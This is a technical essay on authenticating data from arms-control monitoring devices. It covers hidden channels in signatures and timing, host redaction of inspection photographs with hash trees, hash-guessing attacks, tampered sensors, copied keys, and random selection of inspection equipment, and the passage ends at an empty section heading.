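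The device can also leak information by sending an invalid signature. The host will block the signature, and the inspector will see a gap, which could carry one bit if it comes at an agreed moment. However, the host sees every such failure and can demand that the inspector replace a device that fails too often.

A device can also hide a message in its public key, which is a long number that the device partly chooses. If the device makes its key before it enters the host's country, it has nothing secret to reveal yet, but a device that makes new keys in the field could hide a message in each one.

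### Why a deterministic signer does not reassure the host

Many modern systems use another method to avoid random numbers. The device computes the number it needs by hashing its secret key and the message, so the same message always produces the same signature. This protects the secret key, which a repeated or predictable number would expose. It also seems to prevent hidden messages, because a device that follows the method cannot choose the number.

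The host cannot tell whether the device derived the number from the hash or took it from a hidden message, because the verification formula is unchanged and accepts a signature made with any number. To recompute the right number, the host would need the secret key, and with the key it could forge records.

A rigged device can easily give the same answer twice, so asking it to sign the same record twice does not show that it followed the rule. The device could attach a mathematical proof that it did, without revealing the key, but such proofs usually contain random numbers too, and the host would then have to worry that those hide a message.

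The inspector could give the host each key after retiring it, as in the delayed-key designs for seismic stations. The host could then recompute every past signature and find any that broke the rule, but only after the hidden message had left the country.

A scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message is therefore much better for the host than a device that is only claimed to produce one. The two are easy to confuse in a specification because engineers call both deterministic.

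### Random numbers that the host supplies

If the parties want to keep the DSA or something like it, the host can take part in choosing the random number. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* sets out a protocol by Simmons for this, with two people in the roles that the device and the host would have here. In the small ElGamal setting it works as follows:

1. The device picks a number, say 3, and sends the host 5³, which leaves 10 after division by 23. This commits the device to the 3 without revealing it.
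2. The host picks a number of its own, say 13, and sends it to the device.
3. The device must now use the product, 39, which is 17 once multiples of 22 are removed. For the message 9, this gives the signature (15, 6).
4. The host raises the 10 it received to the 13th power, gets 15, and sees that this matches the first half of the signature.

The device tried to send 3 but ended up using 17, which it could not have predicted when it made its commitment. The host has confirmed this without learning either number. The second half of the signature is determined by the first half, the message and the key, so the device cannot choose it.

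The elliptic-curve version of the DSA, now more common than the original, is an exception. Each signature has an equally valid twin with the same first half and a different second half. The signer can hide one bit per signature by choosing between the twins, unless the parties agree to allow only the one with the smaller second half. The host can enforce this rule itself, since anyone can convert one twin into the other.

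A more serious gap is that the device learns the host's number before it signs. It can compute the signature in advance and, if the result does not contain the bits it is meant to leak, report a fault and start again. To control one bit in every signature, the device would have to abandon an average of one exchange for each one it completed. To control ten bits, it would have to abandon about a thousand. The host can count the abandoned exchanges and treat a high failure rate as a violation, so the device can still leak data, but very little.

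The inspector also has reason for caution. If a power cut made the device use the same commitment twice, the host could answer with two different numbers and use the two resulting signatures to calculate the secret key. The device must therefore destroy the secret number behind each commitment immediately after using it, and a host that controls the power supply can test this by cutting the power as often as it likes.

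Simmons also found that the host can use the protocol to hide a message of its own in the device's signature, by choosing its number to suit the message. This Cuckoo's Channel, as he named it, would worry someone whose own signature carried a stranger's message. It matters much less for a treaty, because the host already controls the territory and can send messages wherever it wants. *Applied Cryptography* also points out that the party who supplies the second number cannot prove to anyone else that a signature contains no hidden message. This is a modest limitation here, since the host mainly needs to convince itself, but it would matter if the host had to persuade an ally whose secrets the station might also pick up.

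### Cleaning the signature on its way out

Instead of influencing how the device signs, the host could change the signature afterwards. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2014) developed the general form of this idea in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*. An ordinary firewall protects a computer from incoming traffic. A reverse firewall sits outside a device that may be working against its owner and aims to "sanitize" the messages the device sends, as Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen put it in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*. The 2014 paper, written after Edward Snowden's disclosures, cites the NSA's planting of a backdoor in a public cryptographic standard as a reason to take the threat seriously.

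For a signed record, the host's firewall would replace the device's signature with another valid signature on the same record, picked at random. This would erase any message the device had hidden in its choice of signature. The inspector can safely let the host build the firewall, because it needs no secret key and the host still cannot sign a different record.

This works only if the scheme lets someone without the key turn one valid signature into another. Some schemes do, but the original DSA does not, and its elliptic-curve version allows only the swap between twins. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also show how to convert any protocol into one with a reverse firewall that stops a tampered machine from leaking information to an eavesdropper. The converted protocol is new, however, so both sides would have to replace signing equipment they had already examined. The inspector is also more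 than an eavesdropper, since it may have built the machine and may share its secrets.

Chakraborty and colleagues note that this work commonly assumes a tampered device keeps its normal function. A device that sometimes sends something invalid violates that assumption. At a monitoring station, the host can deal with much of this by refusing to forward anything that fails the check. Deliberate failures then leave the same small leak as before.

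For new equipment, a scheme with one valid signature per message is probably the simpler choice. The host only has to test the key at installation and then run the standard check, whereas a firewall has to work correctly, with good random numbers, for as long as the station runs.

### Timing, formats and the last digits

None of these remedies stops a device from hiding a message outside the signature, such as in the timing of its records. A device that can send each record at any millisecond within a second has about 1,000 possible send times. Its choice could carry almost ten bits, enough for a silo number, even if the record and signature contained nothing hidden.

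The host can easily close most of this timing channel because it already holds each record in a buffer while checking it. If it releases every record exactly on the second, the inspector learns nothing from when the device sent it. The buffer has to be longer than the longest delay the parties allow, and any record that arrives later leaves a visible gap. Devices that record only when something happens, such as motion-triggered cameras, are harder to handle because the time of the event is part of what the inspector wants to know. Sending on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has happened, removes the device's choice of when to send.

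The data format should also leave the device little room to hide a message. Fields should have a fixed length, with only one way to write each value and no spare bytes. The time stamp should be no finer than necessary. If the treaty needs times to the second, a device that also reports microseconds has six extra digits, or about 20 bits, in which to hide data, and the host cannot remove them without breaking the signature.

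Hidden messages are difficult to rule out in the unpredictable last digits of the measurement, even if the host has its own seismometer for comparison. Anderson considers a device that can change one bit in every hundred without anyone noticing. The device divides the record into blocks of 100 bits and, where necessary, flips one bit to make the number of ones in the block odd or even, so each block carries one hidden bit. At the seismic channel's 1,600 bits a second, this comes to 16 hidden bits a second, or about 170 kilobytes a day.

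Statistical tests on such a record are unlikely to reveal a hidden message. If the ones and zeros in the original data are split 60 to 40, for example, the split between odd and even sums is 52 to 48 for pairs of bits and 50.4 to 49.6 for groups of three. For blocks of 100 it is almost exactly equal, whether or not the device has hidden anything in them. Anderson still thinks a hider can never be completely safe here, because the warden may have a better model of the noise. He suggests that a purist would feel certain only with a subliminal channel of Simmons's type, where the random bits really are random.

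Anderson distinguishes a passive warden, who can only pass or stop a message, from an active one, who can alter it. If the device can change the data slightly without spoiling them, an active warden can do the same by adding noise. But the warden does not know which bits carry the hidden message, so the noise usually only reduces the hidden channel's capacity.

The host can read signed data but cannot change it, so it is a passive warden for everything the signature covers. If the host added noise to the seismic readings or rounded them, the inspector would reject the record as altered. The host therefore cannot remove any message that the inspector's designers hid in the last digits.

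Any rounding must therefore happen before the device signs, and the parties have to agree on it when they design the station. The host can at least check that only the agreed number of digits leaves the country. But the signals of a small or muffled explosion are close to the noise level. Dropping one binary digit doubles the smallest step that the record can show. Once the steps are larger than the noise, each further digit dropped raises the magnitude of the weakest explosion the station can detect by about 0.3. If the host insisted on removing every unpredictable digit, the inspector would lose the weakest signals, which are the main reason for putting a station inside the country.

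## Host review and redaction before release

A host can forward or block a signed seismic record but cannot edit it. Hosts can accept this because the record contains little besides ground motion. Photographs are harder to release because they can show more than the inspector needs. For example, a close-up of a seal in a nuclear weapons plant may also show a drawing on the bench behind it. The host will want to review the picture before releasing it, and perhaps to cut out the corner with the drawing. The inspector then has to decide whether the picture that arrives is the one the camera took.

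### Two instant prints

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, handled host review with Polaroid cameras. Under its inspection protocol, in the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors brought the camera but could not operate it. The host's escort took the pictures they requested. The camera had to produce duplicate instant prints, and each side kept one. In practice the escort took two photographs, according to the Federation's history of the inspections, *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*.

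The instant photographs needed no cryptography. Because the prints developed on the spot, the host knew exactly what the inspectors were taking home. Each side had a print, so comparing the two would reveal any retouching. Inspectors photographed things that the escort could not explain, so there were few pictures to dispute.

Hughes (2021), in *Review and Redaction-Tolerant Image Verification Using Cryptographic Methods*, says the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) has the same rule, but the treaty's text is looser. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors could photograph tanks and other limited equipment themselves, with video, instant-print or 35 mm cameras. Only pictures of an unresolved ambiguity had to be instant prints. A roll of 35 mm film leaves the country undeveloped, so the host cannot review it.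 Instead, the host's escort had to approve any photograph of a sensitive point, and of most building interiors, before it was taken.

Hughes, of AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, expects future inspectors to need digital cameras because they would compare seals, weld patterns and other identifying marks in fine detail and take many more pictures. Letterpress, a mock inspection that Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States ran in 2017, produced several hundred photographs.

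### Hashing the picture at capture

In an on-site inspection, the inspector stands beside the camera and can collect each picture's hash on the spot. Hughes's method works as follows:

1. The camera takes the picture, and a small computer attached to it hashes the file at once.
2. The inspector keeps the hash, a string of 64 characters, on paper or on a small memory card.
3. The host keeps the picture and reviews it in private.
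4. The host releases the picture. The inspector hashes it and compares the result with the string from the inspection.

If the hash of the released picture matches the hash the inspector already has, nobody has changed the picture since the computer hashed it. If the host withholds the picture, the inspector has only the 64-character hash.

The method uses no key, so there is no key to steal. Because each file has only one hash, the pictures fully determine the device's output. The host can therefore hash every picture itself before the inspector leaves and confirm that the inspector's list contains only those hashes.

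The host should insist on doing this, because another of Hughes's safeguards is weak. He suggests storing the hashes on a card of about 256 kilobytes, which he says is too small to hold a picture. But a compressed photograph of modest size fits easily into 256 kilobytes, and 300 hashes written as text take up less than 20, which would leave a rigged computer plenty of room for a stolen image.

Hughes built a prototype from a Canon camera and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. In a real inspection under his proposal, the host would supply the camera and a blank memory card, and the inspector would supply the computer that does the hashing. The host would keep both devices afterwards and could take the computer apart. Hughes would prefer purpose-built hardware because the Raspberry Pi's operating system would be hard for either side to check.

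A list of hashes is enough to convince the inspector who watched the pictures being taken, but a third country would have to trust the inspector. The two sides could address this by signing the list in the same way that the INF protocol required an inspector and an escort to sign each measurement when they took it.

### Pictures prepared in advance

A host that supplies the camera could load it with pictures beforehand, because close-ups of seals are easy to predict. If the camera delivered last month's picture of an intact seal, the computer would hash it and every later check would succeed.

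Hughes's main defense is to include in the picture a totem, an object known only to the inspector before the inspection begins. The crudest totem is the inspector, photographed in a position and with a gesture chosen on the spot. For a close-up of a seal, the inspector might lay a marked card across one edge at an odd angle. The totem has to vary between visits, because a host that has repeatedly seen the same card in the same place can prepare for it.

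He also suggests that the inspector pick the moment of each picture and write down the second, while the camera records the time in the file as part of the hashed data. This is much weaker, because a doctored camera can write the current time into an old picture.

Hughes concedes that a sophisticated host could also insert the totem into a prepared picture as the shutter clicks, and he claims only that his measures make cheating harder. That claim is fair for the totem, because the camera would have to recognize an unfamiliar object, cut it out and match its light and shadow in the moment before the computer received the file. Image-editing software is improving quickly, so it is hard to say how long this will remain difficult.

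He offers a stronger alternative, in which the inspector supplies the camera and leaves it behind, or both sides agree on a commercial model. The host then has to worry about a hidden transmitter, but not about the camera's memory, which never leaves the site.

### Withholding one part in eight

If the host blacks out the drawing on the bench, the file changes and so does its hash. With a single hash for each picture, the host has to release all of it or none. Hughes gets around this with a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised. His example uses eight parts:

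1. The computer cuts the picture into eight equal parts and hashes each part.
2. It joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes, and once more to get a single one, called the root.
4. The inspector takes away the root, which is no longer than an ordinary hash.

Hughes demonstrated this on a photograph from Letterpress that shows inspectors on their way to a weapon store. For the test, he treated a sheet of paper in one person's hand as secret. The sheet was in part 5, at the bottom left. The host would release the other seven parts and the original hash of part 5. The inspector hashes the seven parts, puts the supplied hash in fifth place and computes the root. If it matches the root from the inspection, seven-eighths of the picture is genuine and every part is in its proper place. The host cannot supply a false hash for part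 5, because the root would not match.

A hash tree is useful when the host releases only a little of a large record. The inspector needs three other hashes to verify one part of eight, and only ten to verify one part of 1,024, because a single hash from higher up the tree can stand in for a group of withheld neighbors, such as parts 5 to 8. When the host withholds only one part, a plain list of hashes would work as well as a tree.

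Withholding an eighth of a picture to hide a sheet of paper removes more than necessary. If the picture were divided into a thousand small tiles, the host would need to withhold only a few. But the contents of smaller tiles are easier to guess, which could expose what the host withheld, as explained below. The date and camera settings are not part of the image, so they would need a block of their own.

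### The Hash Box

Hughes later worked with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, on a device that only hashes files. *The Hash Box* (Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype built around an off-the-shelf microcontroller board. Someone inserts the memory card that holds the inspection's files, and the box hashes each file, sorts the hashes numerically and hashes the sorted list. It then shows this root hash on a small screen, eight characters at a time, so that everyone can write it down. Both sides have to keep the card in sight until then, because the box cannot detect changes made before hashing.

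The sorted list replaces the Merkle tree and saves memory, since the box does not have to store file names to keep the files in order. But the root shows only which files were on the card, not what they were called, so a host could swap the names of the pictures of two seals without changing the root. Hughes and colleagues note that the names could be included in the calculation if they matter, and for seals they surely do. Sorting would be a bad choice for the parts of a single picture, because the host could rearrange them.

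The parts cost about $100. The low price matters because the side that did not supply the box receives it after each inspection and can examine it. The designers chose a weak processor to leave less room for hidden functions. Its 32 kilobytes of working memory hold a few hundred hashes, roughly enough for one exercise the size of Letterpress. Storing eight hashes for each of 300 pictures would take about 77 kilobytes. The box could avoid storing them all at once by finishing the hash tree for one picture before starting the next, but the prototype redacts only whole files.

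The host reviews the files in a separate computer program and marks those it will withhold. The program copies the others to a new card, along with a list of the withheld files' names and hashes. The inspector's copy of the program combines these hashes with those of the released files to recompute the root, so the inspector always knows how many files the host withheld.

Hughes and colleagues showed that the root from the box matched the root that a PC computed from the same card. The roots still matched when the team removed one file and supplied only its hash, but not when the team drew a red circle on a jacket lapel in one picture after the box had reported its root. These tests show that the software behaves as the mathematics implies, but not how well the box would resist someone who tried to subvert it.

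The next version is meant to let users check the box's own program, or firmware. If someone resets the box without a card, it will hash the firmware and display the result. A doctored box could display the correct hash from memory, so the designers plan to add 32 switches. The inspector will set them at random, and the box will hash the resulting number followed by the firmware. The switches have about four billion settings, and storing a hash for each would take some 137 gigabytes, about a million times the box's program memory.

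The number has to come first because a hash function processes a file from beginning to end. If the number came last, a doctored box could store one intermediate result and finish the calculation from there.

A doctored box could keep a clean copy of the original firmware and hash that copy instead. There is room for both because the real firmware fills only about a quarter of the program memory. Hughes and colleagues plan to look at filling the empty space with pseudorandom numbers, so that a cheater would have to delete something the check covers to make room. The numbers must not come from a short formula, because the doctored program could rerun it instead of storing them.

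### The Red Box

The Hash Box needs people from both sides to be present, but sensors that monitor a storage vault for months have to authenticate their data unattended. PNNL's Red Box, the signing unit that Benz and colleagues presented in 2014, is designed for this case. It serves a group of sensors, and the parties can add or remove sensors without redesigning the system. The host can review and redact the signed data.

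The natural design is for each sensor to authenticate its data to the box with a shared secret key, which requires little computation from a small processor, and for the box to sign the data with a private key. The host then has only one signing device to examine for hidden channels.

An ordinary signature fails if the host deletes even one word. To allow redaction, the box has to sign either a root hash or each small piece of the record separately. If it signs a root hash, the inspector checks that signature once and then verifies the released pieces against the root, as with Hughes's photograph.

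If the monitoring equipment signs pieces of data separately, the host could drop some of them without leaving a trace, so the pieces have to be numbered. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) numbered them in a protocol for door switches, motion detectors, cameras and seal monitors.

### Guessing what a hash conceals

A very short withheld text can be recovered from its hash by hashing every possible text until one matches. Hughes nevertheless assures the host that nobody can reconstruct a withheld part from its hash. He illustrates this with the hashes of three short texts and concludes that nothing can be inferred about the original text. One of the three is "NTV", which a computer can find almost instantly by hashing all 17,576 combinations of three capital letters.

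A hash cannot be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result matches. Hashing therefore protects a secret only if there are too many plausible values to try. A yes-or-no field takes at most two trial hashes, and a field with 2²⁰ possible values takes about a million, which an ordinary laptop can compute in less than a second.

This hardly threatens the photograph in Hughes's example. An eighth of a ten-megapixel picture contains more than a million pixels, and camera noise makes many of them slightly unpredictable, so even an inspector who knew every object in the scene could not guess the exact file. Small tiles are easier to guess. A tile that shows only an overexposed white wall may have the same maximum value in every pixel, so the inspector could identify it with a single guess.

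Written records are even more vulnerable to guessing. Hughes and colleagues mention electronic access logs as something the Hash Box might handle. Suppose a system hashed each log entry separately and the host withheld the name and time in one of them. An inspector with a list of 500 employees would have to try at most 720,000 combinations (500 names times 1,440 minutes) to learn who opened the door that day and when.

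An inspector who has the hash of a withheld document can also use it to check whether a copy supplied by a spy is genuine. If the host withholds the same file at two inspections, matching hashes show that it has not changed.

### A random value for each part

Hashing each part together with a random value that the inspector does not know keeps the inspector from guessing a withheld part from its hash. With 128 random bits attached, even a yes-or-no field has about 2¹²⁹ possible inputs, far too many to try. The host releases a part's random value along with the part, so that the inspector can recompute the hash, and withholds the value when it withholds the part.

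Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, use this remedy for a very small secret. Their system checks whether an object is a warhead of a given type by comparing its gamma rays with a template. The template consists of the counts in 12 energy bands, which the host stores on a punched card. The inspector sees only the card's hash and uses it at each later inspection to confirm that the host is still using the same card.

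The 12 numbers take up 288 bits on the card, but they are much easier to guess than 288 random bits. They always add up to 262,144, so eleven of them determine the twelfth. If an inspector who understood the physics could narrow each of the eleven to ten values, 100 billion guesses would remain, which a fast graphics card could work through in minutes. Glaser and colleagues therefore leave 208 bits on the card for padding that the host chooses. The padding has to be random, because blank padding would give no protection.

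Their card can also be redacted without electronics. The two sides agree on a mask with holes in it and lay it over the card, so that the inspector sees only some of the punched bits. One mask shows only the leading bits of certain counts. If those are all zero, the inspector learns that each count is below, say, 8,192, but not its exact value. This is often more useful than showing or hiding the whole number.

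*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes giving every warhead a "passport", a chain of entries with fields such as time, location, status and type of operation. The state hashes each field together with a separate secret value, builds a Merkle tree over the fields and sends the other side only the root. Locations and operations come from fixed lists, so without the secret values the other side could identify most of them within a few hundred guesses. Storing a random value for every field would be inconvenient in a ledger with thousands of entries, so the state computes the values from one secret key and each field's position. But anyone who steals the key can then guess fields in every entry the state has ever sent.

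Perry and Zhukov also address distrust of the hash function itself. They hash everything twice, with an American standard and a Russian one, and join the two results. They argue that a weakness in one function would then do no harm. They are right about forgery, because a state that wanted to swap one entry for another would have to defeat both functions at once. But joining the hashes doesn't protect secrecy, and if anything weakens it, because a flaw in either function could reveal the entries. If the Russian function had a flaw that let Moscow recover what went into it, the American hash would not protect American entries.

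### Who should choose the value

If the inspector chooses or can predict the random values, the guessing attack still works. The host therefore can't let an inspector-built device generate the values unsupervised, because the device could compute them from a key the inspector already has. The device could also hide messages in the values, since the inspector receives the values for the released parts.

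The host should therefore choose the random value that is hashed with the data. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, whoever picks the inputs, so the host could not later find a different value that makes a false picture fit the old hash. The designers only need to fix the length of the random value. Otherwise a host could claim that the boundary between the value and the data lay somewhere else, and present the same string of bits as a different record.

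In Hughes's arrangement, the host would load its random values into the inspector's hashing computer before the first picture. This is acceptable because the computer stays with the host after the inspection. Before the inspector leaves, the host would recompute each root from its own pictures and values. If the roots match, the computer used the host's values and the roots carry no hidden message.

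The host also has to keep the values. If it lost one, it could never prove what a withheld part contained.

### What withheld data mean

Hashing guarantees that the released parts are genuine and that the gaps are visible, but it does not show that the host had a legitimate reason to withhold the rest. If a picture shows a broken seal, the host can withhold the part with the seal, release the rest and pass every cryptographic check. Neither Hughes nor Hughes and colleagues set a limit on how much a host may withhold, so the treaty has to set one.

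The CFE rules on physical access are a useful model. The host could put covers over sensitive equipment and keep inspectors out of sensitive points, which were to be "as limited as possible" in number and extent. But whenever the host hid something, its escort had to declare whether any tanks, aircraft or other limited weapons were there and, if so, how many and what type. The host then had to show or declare them and satisfy the inspectors that there were no more. It could also refuse access to containers less than two meters across in any dimension, since these were unlikely to conceal a tank.

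The same approach could apply to data. For each part it withheld, the host would give a reason from an agreed list and declare whether the part shows anything the treaty covers. This is better for the inspector than an unexplained redaction because a false declaration would itself be a violation, but the inspector would still be relying on the host's word.

Quotas on redaction are cruder. Suppose inspectors take 300 pictures, each divided into eight parts, and the treaty lets the host withhold 1 percent of the parts, or 24. The host could hide one broken seal within this quota, but not 40. A quota therefore helps when cheating must be widespread to matter, as it would with a large hidden stockpile, but it is nearly useless against a single important violation.

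Protecting the subject of each picture from redaction would be more effective. The parties could agree that a photograph of a seal counts only if the host releases the part showing the seal, however much of the background it removes. If the host withholds that part, the inspector would treat the seal as unchecked and ask for another picture, with a cloth over whatever was sensitive.

This requires the host to finish its review while the inspectors are still there. The INF protocol allowed four hours after an inspection for the final paperwork. In that time, a single reviewer would have 48 seconds for each of 300 pictures. Several reviewers could finish, but a host that wanted to delay would have a plausible excuse.

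Another option is to let the inspector choose what the host reveals. In Perry and Zhukov's system, each side periodically picks entries from the other's ledger and names the fields it wants to see. The host then reveals those fields, along with the hashes that link them to the root it sent earlier. The host cannot know in advance which entries the inspector will pick, so it cannot record only those entries truthfully.

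Opening a field can reveal more than its contents. Perry and Zhukov give the example of an entry that shows maintenance at a particular site. Under their rules, a warhead cannot change location without a transport entry, so the previous entry, though still sealed, must have the same location. A host that agrees to open one field has to work out what else the inspector could infer from it under the ledger's rules.

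The inspector could also open redactions at random. Suppose a host has withheld 40 parts and one of them hides a violation. If the inspector may pick ten to view on a screen in the host's building, without taking a copy, the inspector will find the violation one time in four. This would reveal some real secrets to the inspector, so the host might more readily accept a neutral expert as the viewer. The hashes prevent the host from showing something other than what the camera recorded.

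For ledgers, a host can sometimes prove a fact about a hidden field without revealing the field. Perry and Zhukov attach to each entry a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data that shows the entry follows the treaty's rules and reveals nothing else about it. In their tests, a proof took about 37 minutes to prepare, including preliminary calculations, and less than 25 milliseconds to check. The technique does little for pictures because it relies on precise rules, such as "the warhead went to a permitted site", and nobody has a comparably precise rule for "this corner of the photograph contains nothing incriminating".

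It also allows for honest exceptions. In one example, a blizzard delays a Russian warhead train by 24 hours, so the journey takes longer than the treaty allows and Russia cannot produce the usual proof. Russia marks the entry as an exception and opens the explanation, which the United States either accepts or refers to a joint commission. Similarly, under the INF Treaty, inspectors recorded an unresolved question in their report with the photographs, and their government could take the question to the Special Verification Commission in Geneva.

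The host need not withhold redacted material permanently. Perry and Zhukov trace their approach to a 2005 National Academies report on exchanging hashed declarations of whole stockpiles, which each side would reveal gradually as confidence grew. A treaty could treat redacted pictures the same way, requiring the host to store the originals and reveal them later. For example, the layout of a workshop may be secret now but harmless once the workshop has closed. If the host then failed to produce the original, or the random value that goes with it, it would have to explain why.

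If none of this settles a question, inspectors have to see the item itself. Under the CFE Treaty, inspectors could look into hardened aircraft shelters but needed approval to enter. If the escort refused entry, they could ask the host to bring any weapons limited by the treaty outside. Similarly, if a host withholds a photograph of a seal, inspectors could ask it to bring out the sealed container. This takes time and may interrupt work at the plant, which gives the host a reason to withhold only what it must.

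## False records that still verify, and disputes over them

A valid signature shows that something holding a particular private key signed a particular string of bits. The inspector wants to know what happened, for example whether the door of a warhead store stayed shut overnight. To infer this from the signature, the inspector has to assume that the sensor responded to the real door, that the electronics reported the response correctly, and that no copy of the key exists outside the device. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the inspector can receive a false record with a valid signature.

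### A sensor that responds to the wrong thing

*CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) outlines the Sandia signing protocol, which covers door switches among other sensors. In a common type of door switch, a magnet on the door keeps a switch in the frame closed. Someone who holds a second magnet against the frame can open the door while the switch still reads "closed". The device then numbers and signs the false reading as usual.

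Elaborate instruments have the same weakness. Marleau (2025), in the final report on Sandia's COGNIZANT project, describes a radiation detector that checks whether two objects are identical. The detector sits between them inside a rotating mask, one half of which has the inverse pattern of the other. The mask lets through from one object whatever it blocks from the other, so the count rate stays constant as the mask turns if the objects are identical. It would also stay constant with two identical dummies. Marleau therefore requires at least one comparison with an item that the inspector already trusts. Any item that matches it can then be trusted too, and used to check others.

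Cryptography cannot help here, because the deception happens before there is any data to sign. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as a camera watching the door, can help because the host then has to fool the camera and the switch at the same time. The inspector can also control the space around the sensor so that nobody can reach the frame with a magnet without leaving traces.

### A device with a hidden switch

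Around 2000, the United States expected to monitor plutonium from Russian weapons in a storage facility at Mayak. Russia was to build the measuring equipment to keep it from revealing classified details, and the main instruments would show the Americans little more than "pass" or "fail" lights. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, warned that such equipment could contain a "hidden switch", hardware or software that waits for a radio signal or a certain set of circumstances and then gives a false result.

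Testing the instrument with a known radioactive source would not reveal the switch, because the host would not trigger it during a test. Geelhood and colleagues wanted inspectors to examine the equipment, or a duplicate, thoroughly in private, and then to verify its state before each use. They added that if the inspector cannot establish that the instrument is credible, trusting the host's declaration about the plutonium would be much cheaper than trusting its declaration about the instrument.

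The inspected state can also alter a device that was sound when the inspector built it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the opportunities for tampering under New START, the US-Russian treaty that limited deployed nuclear warheads. Inspectors who brought their own neutron counters had to send them to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle the counters during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored them between uses. To check the counters, inspectors mostly confirmed that they responded to a test source.

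### A private key in two places

A host that has copied the private key can falsify records without tampering with the sensor. If the device tries to send record 4,121 showing an explosion, the host can block it and send its own record 4,121 showing quiet ground. The replacement has the right time and a valid signature, so the inspector sees no gap in the records.

The devices that Brotz describes destroy the private key when they detect tampering, but a key can also escape without anyone opening the case. In the small ElGamal example used earlier, a device with the secret key 7 signed the message 9 with the pair (10, 9), using 3 as its random number. Suppose a faulty random-number generator supplies 3 again for the message 14. The signature is then (10, 18), and the repeated 10 alerts the host, which can work out the key:

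1. The second halves of the two signatures differ by 9 and the messages differ by 5. The random number times 9 must therefore leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 22, so it was 3.
2. In the first signature, the secret key times 10, plus 3 × 9, must leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 22. Only 7 and 18 fit.
3. The host raises 5 to each power and divides by 23. The power 7 leaves the public key, 17, so the secret key is 7.

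These steps are nearly as quick with numbers hundreds of digits long.

The inspector's best chance of noticing a copied key is to have the device keep its own records and, on the next visit, compare them with the records that arrived over the line. Two different records numbered 4,121, both with valid signatures, would show that the key had been copied or that the device had signed two records with the same number, but not who was responsible.

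### The Los Alamos proposal

The most developed joint remedy for altered devices is random selection, which MacArthur and colleagues proposed at Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory. The two sides design the device together, and the host certifies it. The inspector then picks one copy at random to use and one or more to take home and dismantle, and the rest become spares. Both sides test the chosen copy at the host's facility before the measurement. Each side also keeps a reference copy of the agreed design. Dismantling should show, at a minimum, whether the copies match the documents.

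The host certifies every copy before the inspector chooses, so it accepts whichever one the inspector picks. The inspector never has to take that device away to examine it in private, and doing so would undo the host's certification. According to MacArthur and colleagues' slides on the proposal, examining one copy counts as examining the other only "if the two remain identical".

To keep the chosen device and the copies identical, the host has to guard the device from certification until the measurement. The inspector has to guard it from selection onward, and also guard the copies on their way home. The inspector has the harder task because the chosen device stays in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues therefore expect inspectors to care far more than hosts about seals and enclosures that show tampering.

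The joint test is the least developed step. Testing a warhead detector requires an object containing kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and MacArthur and colleagues could not see how to put one in place without the host knowing which object it was. A generator of artificial pulses could test everything except the detectors, but they had not examined that option in detail.

In a simpler test that Marleau describes, both sides keep a neutron source in joint custody. The inspectors choose its distance and the orientation of the mask, the host puts everything in position, and the inspectors compare the count with the number they expect. The host has every reason to cooperate because it wants the device to pass, but it also knows that a test is under way, so it would keep any hidden switch off. Marleau's team replaced the computer with a single simple counter, which leaves much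 less room to hide such a switch and is probably the more valuable precaution.

The argument over who examines the device last is also easier to settle if the device never stores a secret. Marleau suggests that inspectors might have full access to the mask detector before, during and after a measurement, since nobody loads sensitive information into it. His team demonstrated a more cautious procedure, in which inspectors saw only whether an alarm had gone off during the real comparison because a count was too high or too low. Marleau also warns that small fluctuations, added up over many repeated measurements, could reveal something about a warhead's design.

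### How many copies to take apart

If the host has altered a fraction f of the copies, a randomly chosen copy is unaltered with probability 1 − f. Inspecting n random copies from a large batch therefore finds at least one altered copy with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, provided that dismantling a copy always reveals the alteration.

| Share of copies altered | 1 inspected | 3 inspected | 5 inspected | 10 inspected |
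|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 25 percent | 25% | 58% | 76% | 94% |
| 50 percent | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

In a small batch, the inspector is somewhat more likely to find an altered copy than the table shows, because he never checks the same copy twice. If two of 20 copies are altered, checking ten gives him a 76 percent chance of finding at least one, rather than 65 percent.

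The assumption that dismantling always reveals an alteration is optimistic, especially when the alteration is a few instructions in a memory chip. If 10 percent of a batch is altered and the laboratory recognizes an altered copy only half the time, each inspection has a 5 percent chance of detecting an alteration. The inspector then needs 59 inspections instead of 29 for a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one.

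Building 59 spare warhead detectors for one visit is impractical, so the scheme has to work with small numbers. Suppose the host supplies ten copies, one of them altered, and the inspector chooses at random one to use and three to dismantle. The chance that the altered copy is used is one in ten, the chance that the inspector finds it is three in ten, and the chance that it is left among the six spares is six in ten. Vavrek and colleagues mention that both the host and the inspector could destructively test unused copies afterwards. If the inspector dismantles all six spares after the measurement, the chance of finding the alteration rises to nine in ten. The host should find this easier to accept than giving up the device that measured the warhead, because the spares have never been near a warhead.

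When the inspector supplies the equipment, as inspectors could under New START, the host is the one who checks it. The inspector brings several copies, and the host picks some at random and dismantles them to look for a transmitter.

Random selection deters tampering better than it prevents it. A host that alters one copy in ten at each of ten visits, with a fresh batch and three copies dismantled each time, has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once and a 97 percent chance of being caught at least once. Whether that is enough depends on the consequences of being caught and the value of a single success.

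### An inspector's monitor in a weapons plant

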